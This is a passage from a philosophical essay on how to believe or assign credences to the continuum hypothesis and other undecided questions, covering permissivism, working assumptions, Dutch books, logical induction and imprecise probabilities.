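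He then describes what might establish pluralism. Suppose mathematicians found axioms that settled, as far as forcing can show, every question up to a level of the universe that includes the continuum hypothesis. Koellner and Hugh Woodin proved that other axioms would then settle those questions equally well but give the opposite answer on the hypothesis. If no theoretical reason favoured either system, the hypothesis might be like the question of whether two distant events are simultaneous, which in Einstein's theory has no answer until one chooses a frame of reference.

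Koellner does not endorse this argument for pluralism. Axioms of the required kind may not exist, and he sees growing evidence for a conjecture that would rule them out. But his scenario makes clear what pluralists would have to show. Until they show it, Ruth can suspend judgement and still hope for an answer. If they succeed, she should stop asking which answer is true, just as someone who learns that Thomas Jefferson never owned a Ferrari should stop asking questions about his Ferrari.

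### Sentences about whole numbers that need large cardinals

Cheng argues that the first of Koellner's tiers is less secure than it looks. The logician Harvey Friedman has found sentences about finite arrangements of numbers that can be proved only by adding large cardinal axioms to ZFC. Cheng asks why anyone would need these disputed claims about enormous infinite sets if a clear conception of the whole numbers settled every question about them. Appealing to the whole numbers to settle the matter would be circular, because the dispute is about how much our conception of them determines.

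Cheng therefore proposes that the justification for taking a side should depend on what a proof requires.

| What a proof of the sentence needs | Example | Cheng's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| ZFC | The Paris–Harrington principle, a claim about finite sets that PA cannot prove | Decisive reasons to accept it |
| ZFC and the smaller large cardinals | Harvey Friedman's sentences that need "subtle" cardinals | Strong reasons, for anyone who accepts those cardinals |
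| ZFC and medium or very large cardinals | His sentences that need "huge" cardinals | A weaker case, and no decisive reason yet where the cardinals are very large |

The smaller large cardinals have the advantage of fitting with Gödel's universe of definable sets. Very large ones are close to axioms that contradict the axiom of choice, and their definitions are too technical to seem obvious. People also disagree about whether Harvey Friedman's sentences belong to ordinary mathematics or are artificial examples. This affects how often working mathematicians will meet the problem, but even an artificial sentence about whole numbers raises the question of what makes it true.

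Cheng insists that lacking a decisive reason is not the same as pluralism, since someone who cannot tell whether a sentence or its negation is true may still think that only one of them is. This also suggests a reply to his challenge. Our conception of the whole numbers could be clear enough to give every sentence about them a truth value without being enough to tell us which.

The reply is especially strong for one of Harvey Friedman's sentences. If that sentence is false, a calculation could in principle find a counterexample. Given some weak assumptions, the sentence is equivalent to the claim that certain large cardinal axioms are consistent. To believe it, Ruth needs a reason to think that those axioms never lead to a contradiction, but she does not need to believe that the enormous sets exist.

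For some large cardinals, the evidence for consistency is good. Koellner explains that it rests on a network of theorems, not just on the failure to find a contradiction so far. In 2006, Woodin announced that he would resign his post if anyone proved inconsistent one of a group of theories at the level of certain medium-sized cardinals, and would demand that the post go to that person. Cheng's grading suggests that there is less evidence for the consistency of huge cardinals.

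### How the hypothesis could have become an axiom

The evidence for an axiom also depends on which parts of mathematics people regard as central, and their view of what is central may be partly an accident. Hamkins (2024), in *How the Continuum Hypothesis Could Have Been a Fundamental Axiom*, imagines a different history of calculus. In reality, Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus using infinitesimals, which are greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number. Critics found the idea incoherent, and mathematicians later rebuilt calculus without it. In Hamkins's story, the founders are a little clearer and place infinitesimals in a second, larger number system, now called the hyperreal numbers. They add that infinitesimals fill every gap between numbers, and that the same laws hold in both systems.

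Robinson showed in the 1960s how to make such ideas rigorous, so calculus could have developed in this way. The hyperreals would then have become as familiar as the real numbers. Around 1900, mathematicians were looking for descriptions that identified each number system uniquely, so that any two structures fitting a description would be copies of each other. In the imagined history, they would have wanted such a description for the hyperreals.

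ZFC with the continuum hypothesis proves that there is exactly one hyperreal system of the smallest possible size with the required gap-filling property, apart from copies of it. If the hypothesis is false, there are several such systems that are not copies of each other, and it is unclear which one calculus is about. Mathematicians would therefore have adopted the hypothesis to make sense of calculus. Hamkins expects that they would soon have found it obvious as well, since people are more easily convinced that an axiom is true in itself once they think they need it. When they later discovered forcing, they would have regarded universes where the hypothesis fails as strange, not as a reason to doubt it.

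Hamkins discusses a gap in the story. Without the continuum hypothesis, ZFC can still prove that one hyperreal system fits inside all the others, and can describe that system uniquely. The imagined mathematicians could have adopted this description and left the hypothesis undecided. Hamkins replies that, without the hypothesis, there would be other natural candidates for "the" hyperreals. This is a reason to find the hypothesis attractive, but it weakens the claim that calculus would have required it.

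Hamkins thinks the story supports pluralism, because sensible people could have chosen different foundations. He recognises that a believer in a single universe can draw the opposite conclusion and treat the usefulness of the hypothesis as evidence that it is true. On that view, mathematicians overlooked this evidence because they happened to develop calculus in another way.

The mathematicians in the two histories also disagree less than they might seem to. The imagined ones believe the continuum hypothesis, while most actual ones have left the question open rather than adopting its negation. Both groups could prove the same theorems, including the theorem that the hypothesis is equivalent to the uniqueness of the hyperreals. They differ in how much they care about that uniqueness and in how natural the hypothesis seems to them. Hamkins can imagine histories in which mathematicians would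 have made the negation an axiom, but he finds the ones he knows of less compelling.

An expert's judgement can also change. Woodin first argued that the continuum hypothesis was false. Later, he developed a new theory of a universe that could contain even the largest cardinals, and then made a case that the hypothesis was true.

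## Taking a side or a degree of belief when nothing settles the question

Ruth can consistently add either the continuum hypothesis or its negation to ZFC, and set theorists have not agreed on an axiom that would settle the choice. She can suspend judgement, but she may want something more definite to reason with. She could take a side without a decisive reason, or use one answer as a working assumption without believing it. She could also assign each answer a credence, or a range of credences if no single number seems justified.

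### Either answer, but not both

An agent may be permitted to believe either answer without being permitted to believe both. A voucher for one free book lets Ruth choose an atlas or a dictionary, but not both. Similarly, her evidence might permit her to believe p and also permit her to believe not-p, while the wide-scope norm of consistency forbids her to hold the two beliefs together.

Someone who thinks people may take sides on open questions can therefore accept the demand for consistency. But they need something other than consistency to show that taking sides is permissible. The continuum hypothesis is consistent with ZFC, which removes one objection to believing it but gives Ruth no reason to believe it.

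In 2005, the philosopher Roger White argued against extreme permissivism. Brueckner and Bundy (2012), in *On "epistemic permissiveness"*, define this as the view that in some possible cases, a person's total evidence would make it rational either to believe a proposition or to believe its negation. Broome's example of a detective who could reasonably conclude either that the butler is guilty or that he is not would be such a case.

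White objects that choosing a side would then be as arbitrary as tossing a coin. Suppose the detective knows that her evidence permits either verdict. If she tossed a coin to choose which one to believe, she would be sure to form a belief that her evidence permits. Weighing the evidence instead seems to gain her nothing, yet nobody would trust a detective who decided by coin toss.

She might reply that she has no such choice, because her own way of weighing evidence leads her to one verdict, even though a colleague's leads to the other. Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, describes a similar situation from two days after the 2020 American presidential election, when he and his friends were watching the same results come in. The make-up of the uncounted districts favoured Joe Biden, but the experts who said so had just made several bad predictions, and the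 Democrats had not won back the presidency after a single Republican term since 1892. Some friends believed that Biden would win and others withheld judgement. There may be no single correct way to combine such different pieces of evidence.

White has an answer to this, because his argument depends on the principle that evidential support is objective (Tokhadze, 2022, *Extreme Permissivism Revisited*). On this principle, evidence that makes it rational for one person to believe a hypothesis makes it rational for everyone. So if the detective's evidence made her verdict rational for her and the opposite verdict rational for her colleague, both verdicts would be rational for both of them, and she would have a free choice after all. Someone who thinks that support depends partly on a person's methods will reject the principle. Brueckner and Bundy argue that White's arguments fail, while Tokhadze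 offers a new one meant to improve on them.

### Weighing truth against error

Pettigrew defends a different reply, which he takes from Thomas Kelly. On this view, even if the evidence gives each proposition one objectively correct probability, people may still differ in how much they value true beliefs (R) and dislike false ones (W). As in the earlier scoring model, belief then requires a probability above W/(R + W).

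Suppose someone is about to draw a ball at random from an urn that contains seven purple balls and three green ones. The probability of purple is 0.7. If Ruth sets R at 1 and W at 2, her threshold is about 0.67, so she should believe that the ball will be purple. A friend who sets R at 1 and W at 4 has a threshold of 0.8 and should suspend judgement. Pettigrew points out that this kind of permission is very common, because it does not require complicated or sparse evidence.

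Ruth and her friend would each do worse to decide by tossing a coin. By Ruth's weights, her belief has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1, so she would do worse if a coin toss led her to suspend judgement. Her friend's expected score for the same belief would be −0.5, so her friend would do worse if the toss led to believing.

White could ask why people should trust their weights, which may be as arbitrary as the coin. For James, such preferences express a person's "passional life", and Pettigrew treats them much like tastes. He admits that people who notice that their attitudes come from their upbringing may stop seeing them as authoritative, and he doubts that anyone can find a neutral standpoint from which to choose better ones. Schwarz, in *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality*, adds that it is unclear what these weights are. He can make sense of them only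 by assuming that rationality is permissive and then inferring a person's weights from the beliefs she forms. The weights would then describe this permissiveness but could not justify it.

Even if the reply works, it supports letting one person believe p while another suspends judgement much better than it supports letting them hold opposite beliefs. If W is greater than R, the threshold is above 0.5. The probabilities of p and not-p cannot both be above 0.5, so two people with the same evidence could never rationally hold opposite beliefs, however much their weights differed. Extreme permissivism has its best remaining chance when the evidence is perfectly balanced and W is no greater than R. The table gives the expected scores when the probability of p is 0.5.

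| Weights | Believing only one answer | Believing both | Believing neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1, W = 2 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| R = 1, W = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R = 2, W = 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

In every row where either answer is permissible, believing both is permissible too. All the options tie when the weights are equal, and believing both is the best option when truth counts for more. Pettigrew notices the problem for equal weights and takes it as some reason to think that such weights are irrational. For larger values of R, he avoids it by treating belief, disbelief and suspension as three alternatives, of which a person can choose only one. Schwarz prefers to treat disbelief as belief in the negation, and then nothing in the scores rules out believing both answers.

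Weighing truth against error therefore does not give Ruth the permission she wanted. It might let her believe the continuum hypothesis while a more cautious colleague suspends judgement, but only if the evidence favours the hypothesis. If the evidence is balanced and she counts errors as worse than missed truths, she should not take a side.

### Working assumptions

Ruth can still use an answer she does not believe. A lawyer can accept that his client is innocent, and rely on it, without having an opinion about whether it is true. In the same sense, a mathematician can accept the continuum hypothesis and use it on Monday, then use its negation on Tuesday.

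Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one context but not in another where it is equally relevant. He also distinguishes acceptance from mere supposition and pretence. If Ruth assumes the hypothesis for three lines of a proof, she is probably only supposing it. If she joins a Monday seminar that treats it as an axiom, and chooses problems and plans a joint paper on that basis, she accepts it in that context.

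Bas van Fraassen holds that scientists can accept a theory without believing it to be true, and his critics reply that what he calls acceptance is just belief. *Acceptance without Belief* (1990) defends him on the grounds that van Fraassen identifies belief with subjective probability, and accepting a theory need not involve giving it a high probability. Ruth's week supports the distinction between acceptance and belief. If accepting the hypothesis required a high credence in it, her credence would have to be high on Monday and low on Tuesday, although she had learned nothing in between.

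Her working assumptions give her much of what a belief would give her in research. She can prove from one assumption that there is only one hyperreal system of the kind Hamkins describes, and later prove from another that there are several. She can keep believing that each result follows from its assumption.

If Ruth derives the same theorem on both days, she has proved it from ZFC alone, because one of the two assumptions must hold in any universe of sets. Believing one answer and working only from that would not show this. She does have to record which results depend on which assumption. If she used a result from Monday in a proof on Tuesday, she could derive a contradiction, so consistency still matters within each piece of work.

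But she cannot learn how many hyperreal systems there are by accepting an assumption. On Wednesday, when she assumes neither, she knows only what would follow from each. She also has no more reason than before to expect the hypothesis to be true, since she chose it for its usefulness to the seminar. If a colleague offered her a bet on whether set theorists will agree on the hypothesis within fifty years, Monday's assumption would not help her decide what odds to take.

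### Credences and sure losses

For the bet, Ruth needs a degree of belief, or credence. Credences let her treat one answer as more likely without committing herself to it. She can have a credence of 0.6 in p and still have some credence in not-p. Consistency now means that her credences in p and not-p should add up to 1.

An argument from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti supports this demand. Suppose Ruth's credence in a claim is also the price, in pounds, that she considers fair for a ticket worth £1 if the claim is true. If she has a credence of 0.7 in p and 0.5 in not-p, she will pay £0.70 for a ticket on p and £0.50 for a ticket on not-p. She has then spent £1.20 on two tickets that together are certain to pay exactly £1. If her credences were 0.3 and 0.5, she would sell the two tickets for £0.80 and have to pay out £1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.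 Ruth avoids a Dutch book on these two tickets only if her prices for them add up to £1.

This leaves her free to choose any pair of credences from 0 and 1 to 1 and 0. Different weights for truth and error do not narrow the choice in the way they did for full belief. If the evidence gives p a probability of r, the expected squared error of a credence x in p is

r(1 − x)² + (1 − r)x² = (x − r)² + r(1 − r).

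This is smallest when x equals r. Pettigrew, following Sophie Horowitz, explains that the same holds for every reasonable measure of accuracy. People who agree about the evidence should therefore have the same credence, even if they fear error to different degrees.

He looks for permission in the choice of starting credences instead, before a person has any evidence or any probabilities to calculate with. Using an extension of the rule that gives the best case a weight of λ and the worst case a weight of 1 − λ, he lets attitudes to risk affect the choice. Suppose Ruth starts with a credence of x in p and 1 − x in not-p, where x is at least 0.5. The squared errors add up to 2(1 − x)² in the best case and 2x² in the worst. The weighted total is

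2λ(1 − x)² + 2(1 − λ)x²,

which is smallest at x = λ, provided that λ is at least 0.5. If λ is 0.7, she can start with a credence of 0.7 in p. By the same calculation she can start with 0.7 in not-p, but the requirement that her credences add up to 1 stops her from doing both. If λ is 0.5 or less, she must start with 0.5 in each.

On Pettigrew's argument, then, one person may lean either way, but only in credence. White's coin example also applies again, since nothing in Ruth's evidence or her attitude to risk favours one of the two permitted starting points. The worry is that she could switch between them every few minutes. Pettigrew answers that someone with a credence of 0.7 in p expects that credence to be more accurate than 0.3, so by her own estimate she would be wrong to switch. He does not regard it as irrational for her to abandon her credences altogether and choose new ones from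 the beginning, but he thinks people seldom do this because it takes a crisis or a great deal of effort.

Schwarz thinks Pettigrew's view permits far too much. Suppose the first 17 birds you see on an island are green. You should expect the next one to be green too. But the view requires a very cautious person to start by giving every possible sequence of colours the same probability, so she can never learn from the birds she has seen what colour to expect next. A bolder person may start with credences that lead her to expect the next bird to be blue. Pettigrew considers requiring starting credences to match any known objective chances, which would help with draws from an urn. Schwarz replies that people also learn from experience where there are no well-defined chances.

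### A market in sentences

Credences about mathematics raise a special difficulty. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from any other truth, including 1 + 1 = 2. The rules of probability then require a person to be at least as confident that the digit is a 7 as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who has not calculated the digit can obey this rule only by luck, and a credence of about 0.1 seems much more sensible.

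Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, developed a standard for reasoners in this position. They imagine a market in which people can buy and sell shares in sentences. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so its price on a given day represents the reasoner's credence that day. The construction has four parts:

1. A theorem prover works through the consequences of some axioms, such as ZFC, and adds to its list of proved sentences each day.
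2. A computable procedure sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence each day.
3. Traders buy and sell at those prices. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out its trades on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
4. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay limited. What counts as possible depends on which sentences the theorem prover has listed so far.

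A procedure is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can exploit its prices. This standard is weaker than the ban on Dutch books, which only someone who knew every logical truth could be sure to meet. A bookmaker could make money from Ruth just by knowing a theorem she had not yet proved. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable procedure can meet the weaker standard for any theorem prover of this kind.

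The prices eventually satisfy the rules of probability. Suppose the prices of p and not-p kept adding up to more than $1.05. A trader could sell one share of each, wait until it was clear that exactly one would pay out, and keep at least five cents every time. An efficient trader could do this forever, so in a logical inductor the sum of the two prices must approach $1. Similar arguments show that the price of each sentence approaches a limit, and that the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches $0.10 as n grows, if no efficient method predicts the digits better than chance.

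For sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute, the limit is strictly between 0 and 1. The proof imagines a trader who starts with $1 and watches the price of one such sentence. She spends 50 cents on a share when the price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. If the price fell towards 0, she would keep buying shares for ever without spending more than her dollar. Since the axioms never refute the sentence, all her shares could still be worth $1 each. She would then exploit the market, so the price cannot approach 0. The same argument for the negation shows that it cannot approach 1.

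If ZFC is consistent, a logical inductor reasoning from ZFC therefore gives the continuum hypothesis a probability that converges to a limit strictly between 0 and 1. This is a consistent kind of suspended judgement, reached after unlimited thought. But the theorem does not determine what the limit should be. Limits of 0.001 and 0.999 would both satisfy it, so Ruth could not use it to show that either was wrong.

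The theorem also applies equally to the continuum hypothesis and Con(PA), the sentence stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If the theorem prover uses only the axioms of PA, and PA is consistent, the price of Con(PA) will settle at a limit below 1, although anyone who trusts PA has an excellent reason to believe it. But Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, explain that a logical inductor does come to trust that its axioms, if consistent, will not produce a contradiction within any specified number of steps.

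The standard also doesn't restrict what a reasoner thinks on any particular day. Someone could set every sentence's price to zero on day 23, and the procedure would still be a logical inductor, since a trader could profit from the mistake only for a limited time. Early prices can therefore be as extreme as one likes. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it wastes resources and they have only poor guarantees of how quickly its prices improve. Ruth has one lifetime to think about set theory, so a good description of where endless reasoning should lead doesn't help her choose a credence today.

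### When one number seems unfounded

Under deep uncertainty, nobody can justify a single probability distribution, even with more time to think. Adam Elga imagines a stranger who takes three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It would be strange to insist on an exact credence that the next object will be toothpaste.

One traditional answer is to divide one's credence equally between the possibilities, but the result depends on how one describes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) mentions two quantities from climate science that are roughly inverses of each other, the time that ice stays in a cloud and the rate at which it falls. Suppose the time is between one and three hours, and the rate is 1 divided by the time. If every time is equally likely, the probability that the ice stays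 for two hours or less is 0.5. If every rate from 1/3 to 1 is equally likely, that probability is (1 − 1/2)/(1 − 1/3) = 0.75. Someone who knows only these ranges has no reason to prefer one calculation to the other.

Defenders of imprecise credences represent a person's opinion by a set of probability functions rather than a single one. They compare the set to a committee whose members have different precise credences, all compatible with the evidence. If the credences on Ruth's committee range from 0.2 to 0.8 for p, they also range from 0.2 to 0.8 for not-p. The demand for consistency applies to each member, so a member with credence 0.8 in p must have credence 0.2 in not-p.

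A range can also show how much evidence a person has. Ruth might know that one coin is fair and know nothing about the bias of another. With precise credences, she would probably give heads 0.5 for both coins, but with imprecise ones she can give it exactly 0.5 for the fair coin and a wide range for the other. A defender of precise credences can reply that the difference in her evidence still affects how she responds to new tosses. If she starts by treating every bias of the unknown coin as equally likely, seeing it land heads once will raise her credence in heads on its next toss from 0.5 to about 0.67, while the same result with the fair coin will leave her credence at 0.5. This reply explains why her opinions about the coins differ, but not why many people would rather bet on the fair coin at the same odds.

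### Deciding with a range

People often have to act before they can reduce their uncertainty. Bradley gives the example of flood defences, which engineers must design before anyone knows which floods will come. Suppose the town council is considering a £40,000 wall that would fully protect the library from a flood. Without the wall, a flood would cause £100,000 of damage. The council's experts use different models, and their estimates of the probability of a flood during the wall's lifetime range from 0.2 to 0.8.

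If the council does not build the wall, the expected damage ranges from £20,000 to £80,000. Two rules can turn this range into a decision. Maximin, the cautious rule, compares the options by their worst expected results. The Hurwicz rule compares them by a weighted average of each option's best and worst expected results, using the same weight λ for hopefulness as before, which is 0.75 in the table.

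| Option | Expected cost at 0.2 | Expected cost at 0.8 | Cost used by maximin | Cost used by the Hurwicz rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the wall | £40,000 | £40,000 | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| Do not build | £20,000 | £80,000 | £80,000 | £35,000 |

The council builds the wall under maximin but not under the Hurwicz rule with this weight, though it would build under that rule if λ were below two thirds. The range leaves the choice open but shows that it depends partly on the council's attitude to risk. A single credence of 0.5 would have led the council to build, since not building would have an expected cost of £50,000, but it would have hidden how much the decision depended on that number. The council still needs to know where the range ends. Under maximin, it would not build if the highest probability were 0.39, so false precision is also a problem at the ends of the range.

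Elga objects that imprecise credences lead to bad choices when decisions come one after another. He imagines two bets on the same toss of a coin:

- Bet A loses £10 if the coin lands heads and wins £15 if it lands tails.
- Bet B wins £15 if the coin lands heads and loses £10 if it lands tails.

Suppose Ruth is offered two bets on a coin toss. The first wins her £15 if the coin lands heads and loses her £10 if it lands tails, and the second does the reverse. If she takes both, she is certain to gain £5. But suppose her credence in heads ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. Each bet by itself then has an expected value between −£5 and £10. If she considers the bets one at a time and uses maximin, which ranks options by their lowest expected value, she will refuse both and miss the certain gain.

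A rule that gives more weight to the higher expected value avoids this but can lead to a guaranteed loss. With λ at 0.75, Ruth would value a £1 ticket on heads at 0.75 × 80p + 0.25 × 20p = 65p, and a £1 ticket on tails at 65p as well. If she bought them one at a time, she could pay up to £1.30 for two tickets that together return £1 however the coin lands. The two prices add up to £1 only when λ is 0.5, and she would then bet on this coin as if she had a single credence of 0.5. So a person can have consistent opinions throughout the range and still make choices that together guarantee a loss.

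Defenders of imprecise credences have replied that Ruth should consider the bets as a pair, since every member of her committee agrees that the pair is worth £5. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some decision rules forbid her to refuse both bets, as Elga has acknowledged. Others think that refusing both can be legitimate. According to the entry, even if no good rule existed, the fault might lie in decision theory rather than in the account of belief, since people who cannot compare two goods face similar problems.

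### Learning that widens the range

A very wide range can make learning impossible. If Ruth's credence in p ranges from 0 to 1, no ordinary evidence will narrow it, because for every credence she might end up with, some member of the committee started with a credence that leads there. A range from 0.2 to 0.8 can narrow. Suppose she finds evidence that is four times as likely if p is true as if it is false. The lowest credence then rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and the highest from 0.8 to about 0.94.

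But new information can also widen a range, which is called dilation. We can adapt an example of White's to Ruth's question about whether the first book the library lent was a novel. Suppose her credence that it was ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. An archivist has found the lost register and knows the answer. He takes a fair coin, writes the true answer on the heads side and the false one on the tails side, and paints over the original markings so that Ruth can't tell which side is which. He tosses the coin, and it lands with the words "It was a novel" facing up.

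Before she looked, Ruth's credence that the coin had landed heads was exactly 0.5. Now she knows that it landed heads if and only if the book was a novel. A member of her committee with a credence of x that it was a novel will calculate the probability of heads as

0.5x / (0.5x + 0.5(1 − x)) = x.

Ruth's credence in heads therefore now ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. If the other side had landed facing up, each member's credence in heads would have become 1 − x, which gives the same range. So Ruth could have predicted that looking would make her less definite about heads whatever she saw. White thinks this is absurd. If she knows that her credence will soon range from 0.2 to 0.8, it seems that her credence should already have that range.

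The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that what she sees is irrelevant only for someone whose credence that the book was a novel is exactly 0.5. If Ruth were nearly sure that it was a novel, seeing "It was a novel" would be strong evidence of heads. Each member of her committee learns correctly, and they disagree afterwards because they began with different opinions about the book. Her state of mind also depends on which side she sees, even though the range for heads is the same either way. The members most confident of heads are those most confident that the book was a novel if she sees "It was a novel", and those least confident of it if she sees the opposite.

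This makes dilation less mysterious, but dilation still causes a practical problem. Suppose Ruth can buy a ticket for 40p that pays £1 if the coin landed heads. Before looking, she expects to gain 10p. Afterwards, her expected result ranges from a loss of 20p to a gain of 40p, so she refuses under maximin. She knows in advance that she will refuse whatever she sees, so she does better, by her present standard, to buy the ticket without looking. This conflicts with Good's result that free evidence never makes a decision worse in expectation. If she used the Hurwicz rule with λ at 0.5, she would value the purchase at 10p both before and after looking, so in this case the problem comes from combining a range of credences with a cautious rule.
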